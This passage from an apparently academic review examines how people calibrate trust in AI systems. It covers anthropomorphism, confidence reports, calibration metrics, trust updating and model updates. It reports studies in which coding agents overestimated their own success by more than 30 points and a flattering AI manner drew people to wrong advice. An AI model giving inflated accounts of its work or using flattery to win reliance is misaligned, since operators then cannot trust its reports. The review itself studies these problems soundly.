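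The links may not be causal, because participants gave all the ratings in one sitting after using the chatbot. Someone who liked the recommendation could have rated the adviser as both more competent and more human-like for that reason. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. Its experiment involved 2,165 people and a simulated language model that answered in text alone or in text and speech. According to Reani and colleagues, people who saw the system as more human-like thought its information was more accurate and the consequences of misinformation were less risky.

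### Autonomy and control

Most of the evidence for fear comes from research on robots, and it concerns their autonomy more than their humanlike manner. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, examined how a robot's perceived autonomy affects the threats people see in it, and concluded that autonomous robots threaten people's safety, resources, and sense of human identity and uniqueness. Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, similarly connect aversion to autonomous technology with concerns about human uniqueness and with how much control people have over the situation.

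People also raise such fears unprompted. Ferrari and colleagues report that Kamide and colleagues showed 900 Japanese respondents videos of human-like robots in everyday life and collected their spontaneous comments. Many feared that someone would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would threaten human relations and identity.

Few of these worries concern whether a particular output is correct. A claims handler may dislike an autonomous system because it could take her job, yet follow all its recommendations because they are usually right. Threat ratings can therefore rise while reliance stays the same or grows. Of the threats Złotowski and colleagues list, safety is closest to what an operator has to judge.

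Control may explain why autonomy doesn't always frighten people. In the driving experiment, people trusted the silent autonomous car more than people trusted the ordinary one, by 0.93 standard deviations. They had switched on its autonomous features themselves by pressing buttons on the steering wheel. The trust comparison has a weakness, since it is odd to ask how far someone trusts the ordinary car to drive in heavy traffic when it can't drive itself. People's physical reactions did not differ between the two cars, and they blamed the autonomous one far more for the crash.

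A better test is a gambling experiment by Kim and McGill, which Reani and colleagues describe. When the researchers put human eyes on gambling machines, playing seemed less risky to people who felt powerful at that moment and riskier to people who felt powerless. If this carries over to AI, the same human-like assistant could reassure an operator who can stop it and worry a colleague who can't. Those reactions would be reasonable because their situations differ, though the assistant's error rate would be the same for both.

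### Ascribed consciousness and following advice

Commentators often worry that people who think an AI system is conscious will trust it too much. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 US adults. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how far ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and how capable it was of 20 mental states such as planning, memory, happiness and fear. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own.

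The advice really came from earlier human participants, so the researchers could control it. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%).

About 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and the average rating was 21.5. People who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT did not switch to its answer more often. If anything, they switched slightly less (correlation −0.10). The statistical test gave strong evidence against a positive relationship but did not show whether there was a weak negative one or none.

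People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more. Among those who saw little feeling in it, which was most people, an intelligence rating ten points higher went with about 3 percentage points more switching. People who saw more feeling in it switched somewhat less. Ratings of consciousness drew on both intelligence and feeling, so Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the two associations may largely cancel out. They also suggest that people doubt an emotional AI's facts because they see it as volatile or biased.

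The extra switching did not make people more accurate. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, statistically indistinguishable from where it started. When two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right half the time, so switching does not improve accuracy on average. People who thought ChatGPT intelligent may have had good reason to expect the real system to do better on country populations, but the advice in the experiment had no such advantage. They weren't told this, and they couldn't easily find out because nobody told them which answers were right.

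Among 410 people, those who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take it. Their reported trust supports the commentators' worry, but the switching data do not.

All of this evidence is correlational, so it can't show what would happen if a company made its chatbot seem more conscious or more intelligent. Designers can change such impressions fairly easily. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that presentation alone has an effect. According to the review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, language models seem more conscious when they use phrases such as "I might be wrong", adopt an emotional tone or refer to a personal past. A system that honestly warns users that it could be wrong may therefore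 seem more conscious as an unwanted side effect.

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of belief. Participants all used the same conversational AI, but the researchers first gave them different ideas about it, and those ideas could make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Because the AI was the same, its performance can't account for the difference. But the experiment again measured impressions, which Colombatto and colleagues found can differ from behaviour.

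Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, randomised the AI's manner and recorded what people did. They gave 462 working adults six population comparisons, and the AI always recommended the answer the participant had not chosen. In half the design it did so neutrally; in the other half it made the same recommendation but first acknowledged the participant's reasoning, called their first answer understandable and fitted the recommendation around it.

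The understanding manner made people switch answers more often, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. It multiplied the odds of switching by 1.80 when the participant's first answer was wrong and by 1.51 when it was right. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times, and she would switch to the AI's answer in 40% of those cases if its manner were neutral. With an understanding manner, she would switch in about 55% of the cases where she was wrong and 50% of those where she was right. If she was right in 60 of the 100, she would gain about 6 correct answers and lose about 6 compared with the neutral manner. If she was right in 80, she would gain 3 and lose 8. On these figures, the understanding manner helps only if the AI is right in more than about 41 of the 100 disagreements, or more than 50 if the manner raises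 the odds of switching equally whether she is right or wrong. She can't tell from the manner whether the AI is right often enough for it to help.

This need not contradict the weak negative result for ascribed feeling. The AI in this experiment seemed to understand people, which Gray and colleagues group with agency, and it did not claim to feel anything. The understanding version was also longer and more flattering, so Mizrak and colleagues cannot separate the effect of apparent understanding from the effects of length and flattery.

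### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing studies that change different things about a system. A photo and a name change how it looks, the ability to steer itself changes what it can do without a person, and a sympathetic reply changes how an exchange feels. Researchers often describe all of these as making the system more human-like, but they don't all affect the same belief about it. Reliance increases most clearly when a system seems intelligent or seems to understand, while warnings about threat are tied to its independence from human control.

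Even a change in appearance alone can raise or lower perceived risk. Reani and colleagues describe a banking experiment by Aubel and colleagues that varied only how human the agent looked. Perceived risk followed the pattern of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel about things that look almost but not quite human, rather than changing steadily with human-likeness. An experiment that compares only two designs could therefore find a rise or a fall, depending on which designs are used.

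Describing an AI product in human terms may have very little effect on how much people trust it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products. One product in each pair was described as something that knows, chooses or tells, and the other in plain technical terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. The combination of product type and wording seemed to matter more. By contrast, in Reich and colleagues' art experiment, calling an algorithm a "machine learning algorithm" made far more people use it. Perhaps "learning" gives people a reason to expect better answers, whereas "chooses" only describes the same answers more vividly. However, Inie and colleagues measured choices between two products, so their study could not detect a change in trust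 that affected both equally.

Studies of perceived risk disagree about whether seeming human-like makes an AI look safer. The financial experiment and Cohn and colleagues' language-model experiment both measured how risky people thought it was to rely on a system's information, and compared people by how human-like they found the system. People who found it more human-like saw less risk in the language-model experiment but slightly more risk overall in the financial one. In both, people with more belief in the system's accuracy or competence saw less risk, so the difference lies in whatever else human-likeness suggests to people. Reani and colleagues propose that a warm tone from a financial adviser can seem like salesmanship. That is plausible for financial advice and less so for, say, a summary of health information, but neither experiment required participants to explain their ratings.

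None of the experiments with cars, investments, country populations or fictional products recruited trained operators. The drivers were 26 years old on average and had a short practice course. The investors, the people who compared populations for Colombatto and colleagues, and the people who chose between products all came from an online panel. Mizrak and colleagues' participants had jobs and recent experience with generative AI, but the decisions they made in the study were not part of their jobs.

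Trained operators could be less influenced by an AI's human-like manner because they see how the system performs over time. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work in which human-likeness affected what people said about trust more than how they acted, which depended on the accuracy of the advice. They also cite an experiment in which people were slower to lose trust in human-like agents that made mistakes. That slowness would be a disadvantage in an operator.

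People with technical knowledge can also come to believe that an AI has a mind. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's internal conversational system, was sentient, after talking with it about emotions and self-awareness. The closest evidence on expertise in these experiments comes from participants with high financial knowledge, whose belief in the adviser's competence depended less on how human it seemed. But they had rated their own knowledge, so they may have been confident rather than expert. Reani and colleagues recommend comparing finance professionals with lay people instead.

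## Can a system's own report of its competence guide an operator?

An AI system's estimates of its own chances of success can help an operator decide what to check if those estimates are accurate. On long tasks, however, language models have given estimates that were far too high and barely distinguished successes from failures. People also tend to act on such estimates whether or not they are accurate.

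### How a system estimates its chances

Robotics researchers call this kind of estimate machine self-confidence. A robot can produce it by simulating the task in advance. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had a robot simulate each navigation task 100 times. A run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for driving into a crater and lost one for every move. A formula weighed the scores above zero against those below and converted the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The operator then read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

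A simulation is only as good as its model of the world, so the framework in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* includes two further checks. One compares expected and actual outcomes on similar past tasks, and the other compares the model's predictions with what the robot's sensors record as it works. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) add a second assessment that checks whether the first is correct.

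There are three common ways to measure a language model's confidence. The first uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took the probabilities of the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions and scaled them to add up to one. If C's scaled probability was 0.46, the model's confidence in C was 46%. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Chat products don't usually show users these probabilities.

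The second method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, as a percentage. This is known as its stated confidence. The third is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. If eight out of ten do, the confidence is 80%. But a model can make the same mistake every time, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

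Suppose a system gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 75 are right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. When confidence varies, testers sort the answers into bands, such as 80–90%, and average the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

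$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

In the example, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. Averaged over all answers, this gives a Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect. If the system had reported 75% every time, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.19.

That 75% figure, though accurate, would not help an operator find the 25 wrong answers. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

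| Confidence reported on 100 answers, 75 of them right | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on all | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 75% on all | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 94% on 50 (47 right), 56% on 50 (28 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Only the last system's reports save the operator money. Suppose an error costs $20 and a $4 check catches 80% of errors. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 25%. With a report of 75% for every answer, her expected cost is $500 per 100 answers whether she checks all of them or none. With the split report, she checks only the doubtful half, and her expected cost falls to $348.

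An AUC of 0.75 is realistic for factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published values and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example of how limiting this is, a model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. An operator who checks the doubtful answers instead of discarding them can keep the correct ones but has to pay for the checks.

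### What people do with the reports

Conlon and colleagues paired 155 people online with a simulated robot that had to cross a grid with hidden craters. Participants could let it drive itself, steer it by hand or abort the task. Some saw reports of the robot's competence based on simulations and others saw reports picked at random, without knowing which kind they had. Everyone also did some tasks without reports.

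Teams failed less often with simulation-based reports than without them, perhaps partly because people aborted more tasks. Conlon and colleagues describe the effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but their test statistic implies a smaller value of about 0.15. The reports didn't reliably raise the trust people reported in questionnaires, whereas better driving raised it by at least one standard deviation.

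People steered more when the report was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when the report was better. They tended to do this whether or not the reports were accurate. An operator who does the same could be worse off with an inaccurate self-assessment than with none.

Even an accurate report may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After each prediction, participants could switch to the AI's. Some saw the AI's confidence as "correct N times out of 10", and these figures matched its real accuracy well.

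People who saw the AI's confidence figures switched to its prediction more often when confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them relied on the AI about equally at every level. Showing confidence therefore improved trust calibration but did not make the final predictions more accurate. When confidence was high, people and the AI rarely disagreed, so there was little to gain from switching. When confidence was low, the cases were hard for people too, and their own predictions were still somewhat worse than the AI's. Some participants also knew a person's marital status, which the AI did not, but this made no significant difference.

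A low-confidence report is useful only if the operator has a better alternative to the system. Conlon's participants could take the controls, but Zhang's could rely only on their own guesses. Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues were in the same position as Zhang's when they answered difficult multiple-choice questions with a model's help. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

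In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave participants a better fallback by letting them all search the web. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% against 80.9%) and was right more often (72.8% against 63.9%). People with no AI were right 74.2% of the time.

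But Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra doubt was useful. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. On those figures, random hedging stops helping once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…", the limit is about 57%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis.

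The first-person group was also right 73.6% of the time on answers without a hedge, compared with 63.9% in the group that never saw one. Occasional hedges may therefore have made people more careful in general. However, people who saw hedges were less willing to use the system again. The hedges did not make the system seem more human-like, which is somewhat reassuring given the evidence that phrases like "I might be wrong" can make a model seem conscious.

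### What users infer from the wording

If a product doesn't show a confidence score, users have to infer the model's confidence from what it writes. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this, with 301 participants and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60.

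Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. This is a problem for operators because suppliers can easily make a model's explanations longer.

People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers selected the cases afterwards, they have not shown that a system that chose its own wording would produce the same improvement.

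Small differences in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Still, the 32-point gap between the last two phrases, which mean nearly the same thing, is hard to attribute to chance alone. An update that changed only the phrases a model uses most could therefore change how much people rely on it.

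### Predicting success on long tasks

Predicting whether a coding agent will succeed is harder than judging a single answer, because the agent can take dozens of steps and any of them may go wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. One agent attempted each task, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. The estimating agent could read files but not run tests.

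| Model | Average estimate after the attempt | Actual success | AUC, before the attempt | AUC, after the attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were overconfident by more than 30 percentage points. An operator who ignored GPT's reports and assumed a 35% chance of success for every task would have a Brier score of 0.23. If she assumed 73% for every task, her score would be worse, at 0.37.

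The AUCs are close to what guessing would produce, and with only 100 tasks, each AUC is uncertain by about 0.12 either way. All three models seemed slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished code, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code draws attention away from how hard the task is.

Asking the models to find bugs, rather than to judge whether the code was correct, reduced the overconfidence. In one task, an ordinary review put the chance that a one-line fix would work at 85%. A bug-hunting review found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and put the chance at 25%, and the fix did fail. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones. For GPT, they lowered the estimates by about the same amount on successes and failures, so an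 operator could have got the same benefit by subtracting a constant from the ordinary estimates. For Gemini and Claude, they lowered the estimates more on failures, but again this could be chance.

Consulting several models wouldn't have been a safeguard either. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction before the attempt about whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

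In the same experiment, a drop in Claude's confidence during a task did not distinguish failing attempts from successful ones. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on successful attempts than on failed ones. An operator who stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have ended good attempts as well as bad ones.

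*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite trend on a different set of software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models tested became more overconfident as they worked. This study also used different models, and the agent doing the work made the estimates itself, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite result. In research tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that low confidence midway did not reliably predict failure, because agents often abandoned one line of search and found the answer through another.

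More capable models are not necessarily better at judging their own competence. On 1,140 short programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they could not, although Claude models showed an improving trend. All the models tested were overconfident.

Training can make a system's reports of its own competence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent in simulated household tasks for confidence that matched the outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did not become worse at the tasks. The agent improved mostly at recognising which tasks it would fail. Telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task remained harder. Reports like these could help an operator decide which tasks to delegate,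 but would help less with deciding which of several attempts to accept.

### When a change breaks the calibration

An operator can learn to correct for a system's overconfidence, but the correction depends on the model and the tasks. If GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its own chance of success average 73% and it succeeds 35% of the time, she can subtract 38 points. If her coding tool then switched to Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates average 77%, the same correction would lead her to expect 39% success, but the actual rate would be 22%.

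An improvement can also mislead an operator. If her supplier trained its model the way Hathidara did and she kept subtracting 38 points, she would reject a lot of good work.

Memory of earlier results can change a model's reports of its competence, even without an update to the model. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, letting them see their earlier results. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the contracts were chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many at first, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Sonnet had become more cautious without getting better at telling which contracts it could do, so it behaved differently at the start and end of the session for the same stated confidence.

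A robot's surroundings can also change. A report made before the mission goes out of date if debris falls across the route. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a robot that continually calculates how surprising its observations are under its own model. When they become too surprising, the robot reruns the simulations and sends the operator a new report.

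Operators of language models usually have to do this kind of checking themselves, but a small audit can show when stated confidence is far too high. After an update, the operator could check 40 outputs chosen at random from those with about 90% confidence. If the 90% is accurate, she should find about four errors, and there is only a 4% chance of eight or more, so eight errors are good evidence of overconfidence. If the system were right only 75% of the time, the audit would find at least eight errors in 82% of cases. If it were right 85% of the time, that would fall to 24%.

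Ten tasks may be enough to reveal an overestimate as large as GPT's in the coding experiment. If a reported success rate of 73% were accurate, a system would succeed on four or fewer of ten tasks about 3% of the time. If the true rate were 35%, it would do so about 75% of the time.

To test discrimination, she could draw another 40 outputs from those with low confidence. If these contain about as many errors as the high-confidence ones, she can't use the reports to decide which outputs to check. Two broad confidence bands work better than ten narrow ones in a sample this small. With only four outputs in a band, the closest possible scores to 90% are 75% and 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated system reporting 90% confidence would appear off by at least 10 points.

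Such an audit includes more doubtful outputs than normal work does, so its overall error rate will be higher than the rate in daily use. Zhang and colleagues drew cases evenly from five confidence bands for their experiment, and the AI was 75% accurate on those cases, compared with 84% on ordinary test data. To correct for this, the operator would have to weight each band's error rate by that band's share of her normal work.

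## How does trust move with experience, and after an update?

An operator learns about a system even without auditing it, because each success or failure she sees shifts her trust a little. Failures shift it more than successes do, much as they would shift a sound estimate of reliability. Her own estimate can still be wrong if she sees only some of the outcomes, or if an update replaces the system she had learned to trust.

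### What one success or failure does

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured these shifts in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* by asking 75 people to rate their trust in an image recognition algorithm after each of 40 trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each trial, they saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. The algorithm suggested an answer, then they made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

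The table shows how trust changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. It leaves out two combinations that almost never occurred.

| Participant's first answer | Algorithm's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
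| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the participant's own answers were the same, a failure by the algorithm lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. At that ratio, trust holds steady if the algorithm is right three times in four. The groups' final ratings roughly fit this. All three groups had scored about 70 on an earlier survey of their general willingness to trust machines. By the last trial, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

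Trust also depended on the final outcome. It fell by 5.0 points when a wrong suggestion led participants to abandon a right answer, but by 3.7 when they ignored the suggestion. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the algorithm was equally wrong in both cases. However, participants chose whether to switch, and those who did may have trusted the algorithm more at that moment and so had more trust to lose, which could account for part of the gap.

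If the bias is real, it affects careful operators most. An operator who catches a wrong invoice before anyone pays it will probably lower her trust less than one who misses it, even though the error is the same.

Participants gained more trust from a correct suggestion when their own first answer had been wrong. This is partly reasonable, since a picture they also recognised may have been easy.

Even one error can greatly affect trust when people have little other experience with a system. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) reports that a single error accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust in a simulated financial advice task with 294 people. An explanation after the error restored trust, and there was some evidence that it raised trust above its starting level. That increase might be justified if the explanation taught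 people when the adviser fails, but otherwise they had no good reason to trust it more after a mistake.

### Trust as a running count

Yang and colleagues also describe a model in which trust at any moment follows a beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a success rate. In its simplest form, the operator starts out thinking every success rate equally likely and then counts what she sees. Her best estimate of the chance that the next output is right is

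$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}.$$

Before any trials this gives 0.5. After 95 successes in 100 trials it gives 96/102, or 0.94.

If trust is $T$ after $n$ trials, another success raises it by $(1-T)/(n+3)$ and another failure lowers it by $T/(n+3)$. A failure therefore changes trust $T/(1-T)$ times as much as a success does. When trust is 0.75, this ratio is 3, about the same as in the picture experiment.

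The stronger effect of failures, which Yang and colleagues call a negativity bias, need not be a bias on this calculation. When a system is usually right, the operator already expects it to succeed, so she learns more from a failure than from another success. This argument assumes that an operator who rates her trust at 75 believes the system is right 75% of the time. It also predicts that the three reliability groups would adjust their trust differently as their trust levels diverged. Yang and colleagues found no reliable difference, but with only about 25 people in each group they could have missed one.

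The steps also shrink as evidence accumulates. After 95 successes in 100 trials, a failure lowers trust by 0.9 percentage points. After 950 in 1,000, it lowers trust by only 0.1. Smaller steps make sense if the system stays the same, but they make the estimate very slow to respond when the system changes.

### When an overruled system is never tested

The formula takes as its input whether the system was right on each trial. Participants in the picture experiment could always work this out, even when they had ignored the algorithm, because there were only two possible answers. At work, people often never find out whether advice they rejected was good. For example, a programmer who rejects an agent's patch and writes her own usually won't run the rejected one to see if it would have worked.

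de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their example is a doctor who decides, with a machine's advice, whether to perform a biopsy. If she performs it, she learns whether the machine was right. If she doesn't, she learns nothing and her opinion of the machine stays as it was. They call this verification bias.

In the model, the machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and she doesn't know which. She follows its advice if she is fairly sure it is better, and her own judgement if she is fairly sure it is worse.

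Suppose a better machine raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a worse machine for 80% and 20%. A doctor whose own accuracy is between the two doesn't know which machine she has. Of her 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. If she has the better machine and follows it, she performs 180 biopsies, and half of them find nothing. Each correct alarm multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, but each false alarm halves them. After 90 of each, she has lost confidence in a machine that is more accurate than she is. She doesn't test the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared, so she misses most of the evidence in its favour.

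She then goes back to her own judgement and performs biopsies on the patients she suspects are ill. The machine had cleared many of them, and some of the biopsies show that it was right. Her confidence in the machine recovers until she starts to follow it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the share of cases needing action is low enough, which means below about 40% with the numbers above.

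When most patients are ill, a doctor can make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better than she is. This may happen if she follows the machine, since most of its alarms will be correct simply because illness is common. With these numbers, it can happen when more than about 60% of patients are ill.

These proofs are about a model, and real doctors have other information. In the example, a better machine raises 180 alarms per 1,000 patients and a worse one raises 260. A doctor who knew how common the illness was could tell them apart by counting alarms, but the doctor in the model updates her opinion only after a biopsy. Still, the analysis shows that someone who doesn't dislike machines can keep overruling a good one just because of which cases she sees.

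More feedback would not make everyone rely on a system equally. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) had people predict a fund's return and decide whether to invest, over 24 rounds with each of four managers, and showed them the return even when they had not invested. Human and algorithmic managers had almost identical returns, yet people differed in how much they favoured one or the other. This was partly because they predicted different returns, and partly because they differed in the expected return they required before investing with an algorithm compared with a human. These two differences were uncorrelated, so an operator can estimate a system's reliability correctly and still demand more of it than a colleague would. If she sees outcomes only when she follows its advice, she will also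 have less evidence about the system, because her higher standard leads her to follow it less often.

### How much should the old record count?

Suppose an operator has seen 95 correct outputs in 100 when the supplier updates the system, and 16 of the next 20 are correct. The old record enters the formula as 96/102, and her new estimate depends on how much weight she gives it.

| Weight given to the old record | Calculation | Trust |
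| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | (96 + 16) / (102 + 20) | 0.92 |
| One tenth | (9.6 + 16) / (10.2 + 20) | 0.85 |
| None | (1 + 16) / (2 + 20) | 0.77 |

How much weight she gives the old record can change what she should do. If an error costs $20 and a $2 check catches 80% of errors, checking pays once the error rate is above 12.5%. If she gives the old record full weight, she estimates an error rate of 8% and stops checking. If she gives it a tenth of that weight, she estimates 15% and checks everything.

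She should give the old record full weight if the update could not have affected the outputs she counts, for example if it only changed the screen layout. The four errors are then probably bad luck, and 120 results are a better guide than 20. If the supplier has swapped in an unrelated model, the old record may be irrelevant, and she should start again.

Giving old results partial weight suits the common case in between, such as a retrained version of the same model. With a weight of one tenth, 100 old results count as much as 10 new ones. The formula doesn't supply the weight, so she has to judge it, ideally from how much earlier updates changed the error rate on her own tasks.

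The new results can also help her choose. If the error rate were still 5%, she would see four or more errors in 20 outputs only about 2% of the time. Unless those 20 tasks were unusually hard, giving the earlier results full weight is hard to defend.

Giving the old results less weight is useful mainly because it keeps the old estimate as a starting point but lets it change quickly. Just after the update, her trust would still be 0.94, instead of the 0.50 she would have if she started again. If the first new output is wrong, her trust falls to 0.86 with one-tenth weight but only to 0.93 with full weight. Her trust would also respond faster to an improvement, reaching 0.98 with one-tenth weight and 0.95 with full weight if all 20 new outputs were right.

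In the one-session learning experiments, people gave improving software about as much weight as its latest error warranted, though they had watched its errors shrink round by round. People therefore do not necessarily keep judging a system by its average past error.

### More accurate, but wrong in new places

A single success rate also doesn't show where a system fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

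Suppose she checks every prediction about younger patients and accepts every prediction about elderly ones. Of 100 patients, the old system got 5 wrong, all of them younger, and she caught all 5. The new system gets 2 wrong, both elderly, and she catches neither. The new system makes fewer than half as many errors, but the number she misses rises from 0 to 2.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with crowd workers, who labeled 150 boxes as defective or not with help from an AI called Marvin. For each box, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and lost 16 cents if wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

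After 75 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers earned more when the update introduced no new errors. When the updated Marvin failed on boxes it had previously got right, workers did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

The payments help explain the result. A worker who knew the old pattern perfectly earned $3.20 per 100 boxes. If the update moved all the errors to other boxes and she carried on as before, she would accept 80 boxes, 15 of them wrong, and earn 20 cents. If she knew the new pattern perfectly, she would earn $3.40. The update could therefore gain her 20 cents per 100 boxes or cost her $3. Where errors cost little, an update like this would do much less damage, and its higher accuracy might soon make up for it.

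To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

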